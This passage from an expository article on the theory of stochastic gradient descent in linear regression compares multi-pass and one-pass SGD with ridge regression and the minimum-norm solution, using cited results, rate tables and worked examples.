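| 0 (gradient flow) | 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.00016 | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.256 |
| 0.0016 | 0.208 | 0.083 | 0.33 |

A ridge penalty also keeps the training error above zero, so the SGD noise persists even when the model has more weights than examples. Paquette and colleagues show that the risk added by this noise goes to zero if the step size shrinks to zero slowly enough that the step sizes sum to infinity.

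### Cars and planes

In 2022 Paquette and colleagues tested the equations on CIFAR-5M, which has about five million small colour images. They passed the pixel values of the roughly one million car and plane images through 6,000 random ReLU features, then trained the output weights with SGD, starting from zero, on 4,000, 6,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 images. They used a small ridge penalty and a step size of 0.8, below the theory's limit of 2 for inputs scaled to length 1.

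They computed the singular values and vectors of each training set's features, estimated $\Sigma$ from all the images, and solved the equations for training and test error numerically, without fitting any constants. Single SGD runs followed the predicted curves for every training set size. As the number of training images grew, training error rose and test error generally fell.

The runs last up to about a million steps, or about 170 epochs at the interpolation threshold of 6,000 images, so they do not show what happens there in the long run. Even in longer runs, the ridge penalty would keep the weights away from the minimum-norm solution.

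The test also uses only one data set, but a different method now supports the theory. In *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Multi-Index Models*, Fan and Wang (2026) derived exact training curves for a broader class of models and recovered the match between SGD and its continuous version for linear regression.

### Faster, and so sometimes better

Even if noise never helps in these models, SGD can have a lower test error than gradient descent in experiments because it can move farther in the same number of epochs. An epoch of gradient descent is a single step, whose size must be less than $2/s_1$, where $s_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $S$. An epoch of SGD has $n$ steps, each with a step size that can be almost as large as $2/\mathrm{tr}(S)$. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the eigenvalues that Paquette and colleagues list imply that SGD can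 move about 11,000 times as far along the gradient-flow path per epoch as gradient descent.

Momentum lets gradient descent close much of that gap. To compare SGD with gradient descent using the best-tuned momentum, Paquette and colleagues define an implicit-conditioning ratio. If inputs have an average squared length of 1, the ratio is $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{max}\lambda_{min}}$, where $\lambda_{max}$ and $\lambda_{min}$ are the largest and smallest non-zero eigenvalues of $XX^\top$. The ratio is roughly the number of epochs SGD needs for each epoch of gradient descent with momentum. The last column below is calculated from Paquette and colleagues' eigenvalues.

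| Data | Examples | Features | Epochs of SGD per epoch of gradient descent with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, raw pixels | 50,000 | 3,072 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 50,000 | 5,551 | 0.02 |
| MNIST, random features | 60,000 | 5,551 | 0.03 |
| Gaussian, many more features than examples | 2,000 | 100,000 | 1.0 |
| Gaussian, near the threshold | 2,000 | 1,930 | 27 |

SGD does well on images because a few very large eigenvalues limit the step size of gradient descent, while SGD's step size depends on the average eigenvalue. This advantage disappears for uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, where the eigenvalues are closer together.

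So if we compare methods after a fixed number of epochs, we may credit the noise with an improvement that comes from speed. The opposite can also happen, because a faster method passes its best stopping point sooner.

### What repeated data are worth

Variation between SGD runs is one part of the test error, and two papers from 2025 derive how the parts trade off as the number of epochs grows. Lin and colleagues study inputs whose covariance eigenvalues fall as $i^{-a}$, with a target whose variance along the $i$-th eigenvector falls as $i^{-b}$ and noise of variance 1. The model receives $M$ random linear combinations of the input coordinates and is trained from zero initialization on $n$ examples for $T$ steps, with a step size that decreases during the run.

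Apart from that noise, the test error is the sum of the error of the best model with $M$ weights, the excess risk of gradient descent after the same steps, and the fluctuation error. For large $M$ and an initial step size near the largest stable one, the parts that depend on training have the following sizes, leaving out constants and logarithms:

- the part of the target not yet learned, $T^{-(b-1)/a}$;
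- the error from fitting label noise, $T^{1/a}/n$;
- the fluctuation error, at most $T^{-(a-1)/a} + T^{1/a}/n$.

If $a > b$, the fluctuation error is never larger than the other two together. Longer training then helps until the first two parts are equal, at $T = n^{a/b}$. Stopping there, after more than one epoch, lowers the excess risk from the single-pass rate of $n^{-(b-1)/a}$ to $n^{-(b-1)/b}$. With $a=2$, $b=1.5$ and a million examples, the optimum is about 100 epochs, and the excess risk drops from 0.032 to 0.01. Until that point, reusing an example is as good as using a new one, up to constant factors.

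In simulations with these exponents, 10,000 input dimensions and 1,000 model weights, the excess risk of multi-pass SGD fell at close to the predicted rate of $n^{-0.33}$, and that of one-pass SGD fell at close to $n^{-0.25}$. The simulations went through the data in shuffled order in each epoch, but the proof assumes that SGD picks each example independently.

If $b$ lies between $a$ and $a+1$, the target depends mostly on a few strong directions, and the fluctuation error matters more. For $a=2$ and $b=2.5$, one epoch at a constant-order step size leaves $n^{-3/4}$ of the target unlearned but adds a fluctuation error of $n^{-1/2}$. Reducing the step size balances the two, so a single pass is enough to achieve a rate of $n^{-0.6}$.

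These results concern SGD runs that stop early. With power-law eigenvalues, their excess risk vanishes as $n$ grows, while the minimum-norm solution's does not, so the gap is negative. Early stopping causes the gap, since gradient descent stopped at the same step would do at least as well.

Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, ask how much fresh data would be needed to match $K$ epochs on $n$ examples if SGD used each fresh example once. They call the answer, as a multiple of $n$, the effective reuse rate, and tune the constant step size separately for each method. Their main theorem covers a fixed number of weights $d$, many more examples than weights, and inputs that vary in every direction. After the model has learned the target, the excess risk is approximately

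$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}.$$

The first term is the SGD noise from before, with a remaining training error of about $\sigma^2$. The second is the excess risk of ordinary least squares, which more epochs cannot reduce. Extra epochs help because they provide enough steps to learn the target with a smaller step size, which reduces the noise.

The reuse rate is about $K$ as long as $K$ is much smaller than $\log n$. For many more epochs it levels off at

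$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{4\,\lambda_d\,d}\,\log n,$$

where $\lambda_d$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. With equal eigenvalues and a million examples, this is about 3.5, so endless repetition is worth about 3.5 times as much data. The logarithm depends on the constant step size. If the step size decreases during training, one pass already comes within a constant factor of least squares, and the benefit of repetition no longer grows with $n$.

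Yan and colleagues also solve a case without label noise in which each input has a single non-zero entry, and some entries are much rarer than others. The reuse rate again starts at about $K$ but levels off at a power of $n$. In a simulation they fitted an exponent of 0.279, where the theory gives $2/7 \approx 0.286$. The rate levels off because repeated passes can fully recover the weights of entries that occur in the training set but leave the others at zero, as the minimum-norm solution does.

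The same pattern appeared in a 300-million-parameter language model trained for 100 epochs on 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. Repeated text was nearly as good as new text for about five epochs. The point where the reuse rate dropped to three quarters of $K$ came later for larger data sets, at about 5.2 epochs for a billion tokens. An empirical formula from 2023 had assumed that this point does not depend on the amount of data.

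### Networks in which the noise does help

The best-known result in favour of SGD noise concerns a model that still makes linear predictions. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, write the weight on input coordinate $j$ as

$$\beta_j = u_j^2 - v_j^2$$

and train $u$ and $v$ instead of $\beta$. This is a simplified two-layer network. Both vectors start with every entry equal to $\alpha$, so the model first predicts zero.

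Gradient flow on this model converges to an exact fit that depends on $\alpha$. For large $\alpha$ it is close to the minimum-norm solution, and for small $\alpha$ it is close to the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which tends to be sparse. If the only training example has input $(1,2)$ and label 2, the minimum-norm solution is $(0.4, 0.8)$ and the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights is $(0,1)$.

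SGD behaves like gradient flow from a smaller $\alpha$. If the current error on example $i$ is $r$, a step changes the two weights for coordinate $j$ to

$$u_j\,(1-\eta\,r\,x_{ij}) \quad\text{and}\quad v_j\,(1+\eta\,r\,x_{ij}).$$

Their product is therefore multiplied by $1-\eta^2r^2x_{ij}^2$. Gradient flow keeps this product at $\alpha^2$, but every SGD step with a non-zero error shrinks it. Full-batch gradient descent also shrinks it, but less, because it averages $r\,x_{ij}$ over the examples before squaring, so positive and negative terms cancel.

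Pesme and colleagues proved the corresponding result for a continuous version of SGD with a small enough step size. With high probability it converges to an exact fit, the one that gradient flow would prefer if $\alpha$ had the smaller value

$$\alpha_j = \alpha\,\exp\Big(-2\eta\,S_{jj}\int_0^\infty L_s\,ds\Big),$$

where $L_s$ is a quarter of the training error at time $s$. The slower the training error falls, the larger the integral and the sparser the solution.

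Their experiments used 40 examples and 100 weights, only 5 of them non-zero, with isotropic Gaussian inputs and no label noise. On average, the squared distance between the minimum-norm solution and the true weights is 60% of the true weights' squared length. SGD reached a lower test error than gradient descent from every starting scale they plotted. Gradient descent ended at almost the same solution as SGD when they ran it from the smaller starting values computed from an SGD run.

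The convexity proof does not apply to this network because neither of its requirements holds. First, the average of many SGD runs does not follow the gradient descent path, because the gradient for $u_j$ contains $r\,x_{ij}u_j$, and $r$ depends on the squares of the weights. Second, the test risk is not convex in the trained weights. Changing the sign of every entry of $u$ and $v$ leaves the predictions unchanged, so two perfect sets of weights can average to zero, and zero weights predict zero for every input. Paquette and colleagues state that their results do not rule out a benefit in non-convex problems.

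For diagonal networks, Pesme and colleagues write that SGD always generalises better than gradient flow, but they prove only that it is biased toward sparser solutions. This bias lowers test error if few of the true weights matter. In the example with input $(1,2)$, the sparse fit is right if the true weights are $(0,1)$ and wrong if they are $(0.4, 0.8)$. For large $\alpha$, where the network trains almost like a linear model, they expect the difference between SGD and gradient flow to vanish, which they observed in experiments but did not prove.

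*High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) reviews later work showing that large steps can systematically improve SGD in sparse regression with these networks but harm gradient descent. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites similar evidence from networks with full weight matrices, where SGD's noise does not let it jump from low-rank solutions to more complex ones. It also cites work that finds the noise plays no role in some regimes.

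When SGD picks examples independently, the number of times it uses a given example in an epoch follows a Poisson distribution with mean one. Fan and Wang explain that in linear regression with squared error, only the mean and variance of this distribution affect the training and test error, so Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance gives the same error curves. In non-linear models, the rest of the distribution matters too. In Fan and Wang's simulations of non-convex problems, SGD reaches different local minima from gradient flow, with different test errors. When the step size becomes very small, their equations for SGD reduce to those of gradient flow in both linear and non-linear models.

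## A single pass of SGD on linear regression

A single pass of SGD from zero usually ends far from the minimum-norm solution, which it would reach with more passes. Its weights contain less of the label noise, but they may also miss a large part of the target. Which solution predicts better depends on the covariance spectrum, the noise and the true weights.

### Bounds for ridge regression and SGD

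Wu and colleagues restate Tsigler and Bartlett's risk bound for ridge regression alongside a bound for one-pass SGD. Both bounds depend on the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $\Sigma$ and the component $w_i^*$ of the true weights along the $i$-th eigenvector.

Ordinary least squares with $k$ weights has a noise error of about $\sigma^2 k/n$. The bounds replace $k$ with the effective dimension $D$, which counts the directions a method learns, giving partial weight to those it learns only slightly.

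For ridge regression with penalty $\lambda \ge 0$, the bound uses

$$k^* = \min\Big\{k:\ \lambda + \frac1n\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i \ge c\,\lambda_{k+1}\Big\},\qquad \tilde\lambda = \lambda + \frac1n\sum_{i>k^*}\lambda_i,\qquad D = k^* + \frac{1}{\tilde\lambda^2}\sum_{i>k^*}\lambda_i^2.$$

The cutoff index $k^*$ separates strong directions from weak ones, $\tilde\lambda$ is the effective regularisation, and $c$ is a constant of at least 1. For Gaussian inputs, if $k^*$ is a small enough fraction of $n$, the excess risk is within constant factors of

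$$\sum_{i\le k^*}\lambda_i (w_i^*)^2\Big(\frac{\tilde\lambda}{\lambda_i}\Big)^2 + \sum_{i>k^*}\lambda_i (w_i^*)^2 + \sigma^2\frac{D}{n}.$$

Ridge regression therefore misses about a fraction $\tilde\lambda/\lambda_i$ of the weight in each strong direction and almost all of the weight in the weak directions. If $k^*$ is larger, the same expression with $D/n$ capped at 1 is still a lower bound, up to a constant.

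For the minimum-norm solution, where $\lambda=0$, the effective regularisation is the sum of the weak eigenvalues divided by $n$, as with the junk features.

The SGD bound covers a run that starts at zero with an initial step size $\eta$ of at most $1/(4\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)$ and halves the step size every $N = n/\log n$ steps. The effective regularisation is $1/(\eta N)$, and $k^*$ and $D$ follow from it as before. The noise error is $\sigma^2 D/N$. The upper bound also contains the signal variance times $D/N$, because SGD's steps are random even when the labels have no noise. If the signal variance is at most a constant times $\sigma^2$, the upper and lower bounds match up to constants.

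Wu, in *A Statistical View Implicit Regularization*, a talk, sets the two bounds side by side, roughly like this:

| | Minimum-norm solution | One-pass SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Effective regularisation | $\frac1n\sum_{i>k^*}\lambda_i$ | $1/(\eta N)$ |
| Strong directions | eigenvalue above about $\tilde\lambda$ | eigenvalue above about $1/(\eta N)$ |
| Share of the weight missing in a strong direction | about $\tilde\lambda/\lambda_i$ | about $e^{-2\eta N\lambda_i}$ |
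| Limit on the effective regularisation | fixed by the spectrum and $n$ | at least $4\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\log(n)/n$ |

Like gradient flow, SGD learns strong directions much more completely than ridge regression does at the same effective regularisation. But one pass has only $n$ steps, and each must be small enough to keep the run stable, so SGD's effective regularisation cannot fall much below $1/n$.

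### Noise when the eigenvalues fall as $i^{-2}$

Suppose there are infinitely many directions and $\lambda_i = i^{-2}$. The eigenvalues after the $k$-th sum to about $1/k$, so the cutoff condition for the minimum-norm solution reads

$$\frac{1}{kn} \ge \frac{c}{k^2}, \quad\text{or}\quad k \ge cn.$$

Since $c$ is at least 1, the effective dimension is at least $n$. The capped noise term is then $\sigma^2$ for every sample size, so the noise error does not vanish as $n$ grows.

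Random-matrix theory gives the exact constant for Gaussian inputs. One first solves

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\mu} = n$$

for $\mu$. Here the sum is about $\pi/(2\sqrt\mu)$, so $\mu = \pi^2/(4n^2)$. The same sum with every term squared is $n/2$. Writing $m$ for that number, the noise error is

$$\sigma^2\frac{m}{n-m} = \sigma^2.$$

The minimum-norm solution therefore has at least twice the test error of the true weights, whether it has a thousand examples or a million.

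For SGD the trace of $\Sigma$ is $\pi^2/6 \approx 1.64$, which allows a step size of up to 0.152. To keep logarithms out of the numbers, let the run use this step size throughout and return the average weights from the second half of the pass. Wu and colleagues note that such averaging replaces $N$ with $n$ in the bound. The cutoff is then at $k^* \approx \sqrt{\eta n}$, the weak directions add another third to the effective dimension, and the noise error is about

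$$\frac43\,\sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{n}} \approx \frac{0.52\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt n}.$$

| Examples | Directions learned in one pass | Noise error of one-pass SGD, up to a constant | Noise error of the minimum-norm solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | $0.016\,\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2$ |
| 100,000 | 123 | $0.0016\,\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2$ |
| 1,000,000 | 390 | $0.0005\,\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2$ |

With the halving schedule, the last figure for SGD rises to about $0.002\,\sigma^2$.

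This large difference depends on the spectrum. In the benign-overfitting example with ten strong directions and a million weak ones, SGD can reach an effective regularisation of 0.08, compared with 0.01 for the minimum-norm solution. Both values lie between the two groups of eigenvalues, so both methods learn the ten strong directions and little of the weak ones. The effective dimension is 11 for the minimum-norm solution and 10 for SGD, so their noise errors are almost the same.

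### What one pass leaves unlearned

One-pass SGD fits little noise because it learns few directions, but this is a problem if the target depends on directions it doesn't learn. Suppose we have the same spectrum $i^{-2}$ and a million examples, with all of the signal in direction $j$. The weight is $j$, so the signal variance is 1, and the noise variance is 0.1.

Along direction $j$, each step multiplies the average error by $1-\eta/j^2$. Averaging this over the second half of the pass gives the SGD column below, apart from a noise error of less than 0.001. The minimum-norm solution recovers all of these targets almost perfectly but also fits all of the noise.

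| Direction that carries the signal | Excess risk, one-pass SGD | Excess risk, minimum-norm solution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.001 | 0.10 | $-0.10$ |
| 300 | 0.085 | 0.10 | $-0.015$ |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.10 | $+0.70$ |
| 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.10 | $+0.84$ |

If the noise variance were 1, the excess risk in the minimum-norm column would rise to 1, the same as always predicting zero, and SGD would do better in every row.

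More optimisation removes the leftover error while adding little noise error. Running gradient descent for 20 million steps with a step size of 1 leaves under 1% of the weight unlearned for the target in direction 2,000. The run learns about 6,000 directions, so the noise error is about 0.006 times the noise variance. The excess risk is roughly 0.0006, far lower than after one pass or with an exact fit.

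One-pass SGD can use fresh data in place of repeated passes, but it needs many more examples. Lin and colleagues work out the best use of a fixed compute budget, measured as training steps times model weights. When the eigenvalues fall as $i^{-2}$ and the target's variance falls as $i^{-1.5}$, the best use of a budget of one billion is a million steps on a model with 1,000 weights. One-pass SGD needs a million examples for this. Multi-pass SGD reaches the same error rate with about 32,000 examples, used about 32 times each, if we ignore constants and logarithms.

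### Constant steps and averaging

*Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2023) gave the first sharp risk bound for one-pass SGD that holds for any spectrum of the data covariance. The bound applies to the average of all the SGD iterates, with a constant step size. The upper and lower bounds match up to constants when the inputs are Gaussian and the noise is independent of them.

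The excess risk has two parts. The effective bias is the excess risk that would remain if gradient descent ran on the population risk with the same steps and averaging. The effective variance comes from label noise and from the randomness of SGD's steps, which remains even when the labels are noiseless.

Including the early weights in the average increases the bias. If $\eta n\lambda_i = 10$ in some direction, the average over the whole pass misses about 10% of the weight, much as ridge regression does, while the average over the second half misses about 0.1%. Zou and colleagues prove a better bias bound for averaging only later weights, and a nearly matching lower bound.

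Zou and colleagues also compared their result with the minimum-norm solution, using the bound by Bartlett and colleagues. For spectra of the form $i^{-\alpha}\log^{-\beta}(i+1)$, the minimum-norm solution overfits benignly only when $\alpha=1$ and $\beta>1$. SGD's excess risk vanishes in that case and also for every $\alpha>1$. The table gives their SGD rates when the true weights have bounded norm, and the noise error that follows from the minimum-norm bound.

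| Eigenvalues | Excess risk of one-pass SGD, at most of order | Noise error of the minimum-norm solution |
|---|---|---|
| $n^{1/2}$ of size $n^{-1/2}$, then about $n^2$ of size $n^{-2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| $i^{-1}\log^{-2}(i+1)$ | $1/\log^2 n$ | $1/\log n$ |
| $i^{-2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | does not vanish |
| $e^{-i}$ | $(\log n)/n$ | does not vanish |

At a million examples, $1/\log^2 n$ is about 0.005 and $1/\log n$ is about 0.07, so SGD can have much less excess risk even where both methods overfit benignly.

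Simulations from 2021 show that one-pass SGD can also overfit. The simulations used 2,000 weights, a noise variance of 1 and true weights $w_i^* = 1/i$, and the results were averaged over 20 runs.

- With eigenvalues $i^{-1}$, the training error fell below the noise variance and the test error was poor.
- With eigenvalues $i^{-1}\log^{-2} i$, the training error again fell below the noise variance, but the model predicted well on new data.
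- With eigenvalues $i^{-2}$, SGD tended not to fit the noise, and it also predicted well.

A second set of simulations had 200 weights and combined two spectra, $i^{-1}$ and $i^{-2}$, with three targets. The true weights were all equal to 1, fell as $i^{-1}$, or fell as $i^{-10}$, the last of which puts almost the whole target in the first direction. SGD performed about as well as ridge regression and, on some of the six problems, much better than the minimum-norm solution. Averaging the iterates from the second half of the run worked better than averaging all of them. The comparison somewhat favours SGD and ridge regression because their step size and penalty were tuned for the best performance on each problem, while the minimum-norm solution has nothing to tune.

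### How many examples SGD needs to match ridge regression

Ridge regression with a penalty of zero gives the minimum-norm solution, so a method that matches ridge regression at every penalty also matches that solution. In *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems*, most of the same researchers asked how many examples one-pass SGD needs to do this. They averaged the iterates from the second half of the pass and tuned the step size. They considered only cases where ridge regression has an excess risk of at most $\sigma^2$, since otherwise it predicts too badly for the comparison to be useful.

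For Gaussian inputs, the answer depends on the ratio of signal variance to noise variance, $R^2$, and on how far the eigenvalues fall over the first $n$ directions:

$$Q(n) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{n\,\lambda_n},$$

with $\lambda_d$ in place of $\lambda_n$ if there are fewer than $n$ directions. If ridge regression has $n$ examples, SGD matches its excess risk up to a constant factor when it has at least

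$$(1+R^2)\;Q(n)\;\log\!\big(Q(n)R\sqrt n\big)\;n$$

examples. Ridge regression may use information from about $n$ directions, and SGD needs about $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/\lambda_n$ steps to learn the weakest of them.

If the eigenvalues fall as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha \le 1$, the number of directions is at most a constant times $n$, and $R^2$ is constant, then $Q(n)$ is at most of order $\log n$. For the worst target, SGD then needs more examples than ridge regression by a factor of $\log^2 n$, which is about 190 at a million examples. If the true weights have no preferred direction, SGD needs no extra examples.

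The guarantee breaks down for the spectrum $i^{-2}$, where $Q(n)$ is about $1.64\,n$ and SGD could need more than $n^2$ examples. A problem with two weights shows that SGD can in fact need far more examples than least squares. Let the inputs have variance 1 in one direction and $1/(nQ)$ in the other, with the whole target in the weak direction. Ordinary least squares solves this with $n$ examples, but SGD needs at least about $nQ$ because its gradients in the weak direction are small. Noiseless labels also put SGD at a disadvantage. Once the examples span all directions, unpenalised least squares recovers the true weights exactly, while SGD still has some error after any finite number of steps.

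In the other direction, there are problems where ridge regression needs nearly quadratically more examples than SGD, even with the best penalty. The target lies in one strong direction, and many equally weak directions have squared eigenvalues that sum to a constant. If $x$ is the effective regularisation of ridge regression, its excess risk is at least of order

$$x^2 + \frac{1}{n x^2}.$$

The $x^2$ term comes from ridge shrinking the target, and the other term comes from noise in the weak directions. No choice of $x$ brings their sum below $2/\sqrt n$. SGD's shrinkage error falls exponentially with $\eta n$, so a step size of order $(\log n)/n$ is enough to learn the target. Steps this small pick up little noise from the weak directions, and the excess risk is of order $(\log^2 n)/n$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, SGD on 1,000 examples has the same excess risk as ridge regression on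 a million.

If each input has a single non-zero entry, SGD is never more than a constant factor worse than ridge regression with the same number of examples, and on some problems the quadratic difference again favours SGD.

Simulations on the same six problems, each with 200 weights, measured how many examples SGD and ridge regression needed to reach a given risk. When all the true weights were 1, the hardest target for SGD, SGD needed more examples than ridge regression by a nearly constant factor. When the true weights fell as $i^{-10}$, SGD needed far fewer examples than ridge regression.

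With a small change to SGD, its excess risk can be compared with that of ridge regression under much weaker assumptions about the inputs. Kahalé (2026), in *Stochastic gradient descent with initial regularization*, adds a ridge penalty during the first third of the pass, removes it for the rest, and averages the weights from the last third. The penalty makes the influence of the starting point decay faster. For every ridge penalty of order $1/n$ or larger, the excess risk of the modified SGD is at most a constant times $\log^2 n$ times that of ridge regression. The proof requires only conditions on the moments of the data. Whether this bound also holds for plain SGD is open.

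The restriction to penalties of order $1/n$ matters because the best penalty can be much smaller. In Kahalé's simulations with 2,000 weights and noiseless labels, ridge regression beat the modified SGD for sample sizes up to 2,000. The best penalty was $10^{-6}$ or less, so the ridge solution was close to minimum norm. On three public data sets with real labels, the excess risk of the modified SGD was at most about three times that of kernel ridge regression. For one of the three, the best penalty was again far below $1/n$, so the theorem does not cover it.

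SGD also needs much less memory than kernel ridge regression. With 30,000 training examples on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, the modified SGD took 260 seconds per run, while kernel ridge regression ran out of memory.

### When one pass reaches the best possible rate

Wu and colleagues collect the rates for power-law spectra, where the eigenvalues fall as $i^{-a}$ with $a>1$. They describe the target with a number $r \ge 0$ for which

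$$\sum_i \lambda_i^{1-2r}(w_i^*)^2$$

is bounded. With $r=0$ this only requires a finite signal variance. A larger $r$ means that the target depends more on the strong directions.

As with the best number of epochs, the best stopping point is where the unlearned part of the target equals the error from fitting noise. Training reaches it when the distance moved along the gradient-flow path (the step size times the number of steps) is of order

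$$n^{a/(1+2ar)},$$

and the excess risk there is of order $n^{-2ar/(1+2ar)}$. No method that sees only the $n$ examples can achieve a better rate over the whole class of problems.

One pass can move a distance of order $n$ at most, because the step size cannot exceed a constant. It therefore reaches the best point only if $a \le 1+2ar$, which is the same as

$$r \ge \frac{a-1}{2a}.$$

For smaller $r$, one pass over the data is too short for SGD to fit the signal well enough, and its rate is only $n^{-2r}$, up to logarithmic factors. For larger $r$, a full-size step would make SGD fit too much of the noise, so the best step size shrinks as $n$ grows. For example, with $a=2$ and $r=\tfrac12$, the best step size shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$.

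The table shows the rates for $a=2$, where the threshold for SGD is $r=\tfrac14$. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Method | $r=\tfrac18$ | $r=\tfrac12$ | $r=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass SGD, best step size | $n^{-1/4}$ | $n^{-2/3}$ | $n^{-8/9}$ |
| Ridge regression, best penalty | $n^{-1/3}$ | $n^{-2/3}$ | $n^{-4/5}$ |
| Gradient descent, best stopping time | $n^{-1/3}$ | $n^{-2/3}$ | $n^{-8/9}$ |
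| Minimum-norm solution | no decrease | no decrease | no decrease |
| Best possible | $n^{-1/3}$ | $n^{-2/3}$ | $n^{-8/9}$ |

These rates are for the worst target in each class. For SGD below the threshold, that target has all its signal in direction $n^{1/a}$, just past the directions that one pass can learn. With a million examples and $a=2$, this is direction 1,000, where SGD left 80% of the signal variance unlearned in the worked example above. At $r=\tfrac18$ and a million examples, the rates correspond to excess risks of about 0.03 for SGD and 0.01 for the best method.

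The noise error of the minimum-norm solution does not shrink as the sample grows, so one-pass SGD has lower test error on large enough samples for any $r>0$, even below the threshold. When the eigenvalues follow an exact power law, gradient descent stopped at the right time is never worse than one-pass SGD by more than a constant factor. For other spectra, one-pass SGD can be better by more than a constant factor.

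## A regression problem where one pass of SGD beats the minimum-norm solution

With power-law eigenvalues, one-pass SGD beats the minimum-norm solution on large samples because it fits less label noise. It can also do better when the labels contain no noise. At the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), Wu and colleagues presented a problem they constructed in which the minimum-norm solution recovers too little of the signal and no stopping time for gradient descent fixes this.

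### One useful direction and a million million useless ones

The problem depends on the number of examples $n$. One input direction has variance $n^{-0.9}$ and a true weight of $n^{0.45}$, so the signal variance is 1, and always predicting zero has an excess risk of 1. There are about $d$ other directions, with $d \ge n^2$. Each has variance $1/d$ and a true weight of zero, so their total variance is about 1. The label noise can have any variance from 0 to 1.

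With a million examples and $d=n^2$, there are a trillion useless directions. The signal coordinate of an input is typically about 0.002 in size, while the whole input has length about 1. The true weight on the signal coordinate is about 500.

Wu and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.2 that the excess risk of gradient descent is at least of order $n^{-0.2}$ for every stopping time, and that this bound also holds for the minimum-norm solution. One-pass SGD has an excess risk of at most order $(\log n)/n$.

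### Why the exact fit misses part of the signal

Leave out the label noise, and let $z$ be the vector of the $n$ signal coordinates, each divided by its standard deviation. The labels are then exactly $z$. As with the junk features, the weak directions add roughly the identity to the matrix in the minimum-norm formula:

$$XX^\top \approx n^{-0.9}\,zz^\top + I.$$

This acts as a ridge penalty of size $1/n$ on the signal weight, even when the explicit penalty is zero.

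Since $\|z\|^2$ is about $n$, the signal direction contributes $n^{0.1}$ to fitting the labels and the weak directions contribute 1. The minimum-norm solution splits the labels between them in that ratio. The signal weight reaches a share $n^{0.1}/(1+n^{0.1})$ of its true value, and the excess risk is about

$$\frac{1}{(1+n^{0.1})^2},$$

which is of order $n^{-0.2}$. For a million examples the ratio is about 4 to 1. The signal weight stops at 80% of its true value, and the excess risk is 0.04. The weak weights supply the other 20% of each training label, but on a fresh input their contributions almost cancel.

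Label noise has little effect here, because fitting it adds less than $2\sigma^2/n$ to the excess risk when $d=n^2$. The minimum-norm solution overfits the noise benignly but still loses a fifth of the signal weight.

### Why a single pass avoids the problem

Each SGD step adds a multiple of the current input to the weights, including its weak part. Because the next example is new, its weak part is almost orthogonal to those already added. The weak weights therefore contribute almost nothing to the prediction for that example, and its error still reflects the full shortfall in the signal weight. On average, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies that shortfall by $1-\eta n^{-0.9}$.

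When a method revisits an example, the weights already contain a multiple of that example's weak part. This brings the error on the example close to zero while the signal weight is still too small, so the updates stop.

The theorem uses the largest initial step size that the earlier SGD bound allows, about $\tfrac14$ here, with the same halving schedule. The step sizes add up to about $n/(2\log n)$. The shortfall in the signal weight then contributes about

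$$\exp\left(-\frac{n^{0.1}}{\log n}\right)$$

to the excess risk, with the natural logarithm. For large enough $n$ this is smaller than $1/n$. The randomness of the steps and the label noise contribute the remaining error, of order $(\log n)/n$.

### How many examples SGD needs to win

The theorem gives rates without constants. Putting sample sizes into the two leading terms shows how slowly the advantage appears.

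| Examples | $n^{0.1}$ | Minimum-norm solution | One-pass SGD with the theorem's step sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 4.0 | 0.040 | 0.75 |
| $10^{20}$ | 100 | 0.000098 | 0.11 |
| $10^{30}$ | 1,000 | 0.0000010 | 0.0000005 |

The two terms are equal at about $5\times10^{29}$ examples, where the model would need more than $10^{59}$ weights. This takes so many examples because $n^{0.1}$ grows very slowly. It stays below $\log n$ until $n$ passes about $3\times10^{15}$, so up to that point SGD leaves more than a third of the signal variance unlearned. SGD's error falls to $(\log n)/n$ only near $10^{39}$ examples.

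Most of this delay comes from the cautious step sizes. The theorem's step size limit is safe for every spectrum, and the halving schedule wastes most of the pass. If SGD keeps a constant step size $\eta$ and returns its last weights, the leading term is $\exp(-2\eta n^{0.1})$. For a million examples without label noise, this gives:

| Method | Excess risk |
|---|---|
| SGD, step size $\tfrac14$ with halving | 0.75 |
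| SGD, constant step size $\tfrac14$ | 0.14 |
| Minimum-norm solution | 0.040 |
| SGD, constant step size $\tfrac12$ | 0.019 |
| SGD, constant step size 1 | 0.0003 |

SGD overtakes the minimum-norm solution at about five billion examples with a constant step size of $\tfrac14$, and at about 10,000 with a step size of $\tfrac12$.

Large steps are safe here because the weak directions are so numerous. Zhao, Li and Gu (2026), in *Settling the Burn-in Gap*, prove matching upper and lower bounds for one-pass SGD with a constant step size that averages only its later weights. For any spectrum, their bounds hold for step sizes up to the smaller of

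$$\frac{1}{2\lambda_1} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{\sqrt{8\alpha\, n\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}},$$

where $\alpha$ is 3 for Gaussian inputs. For this problem with a million examples, the limit is about 50.

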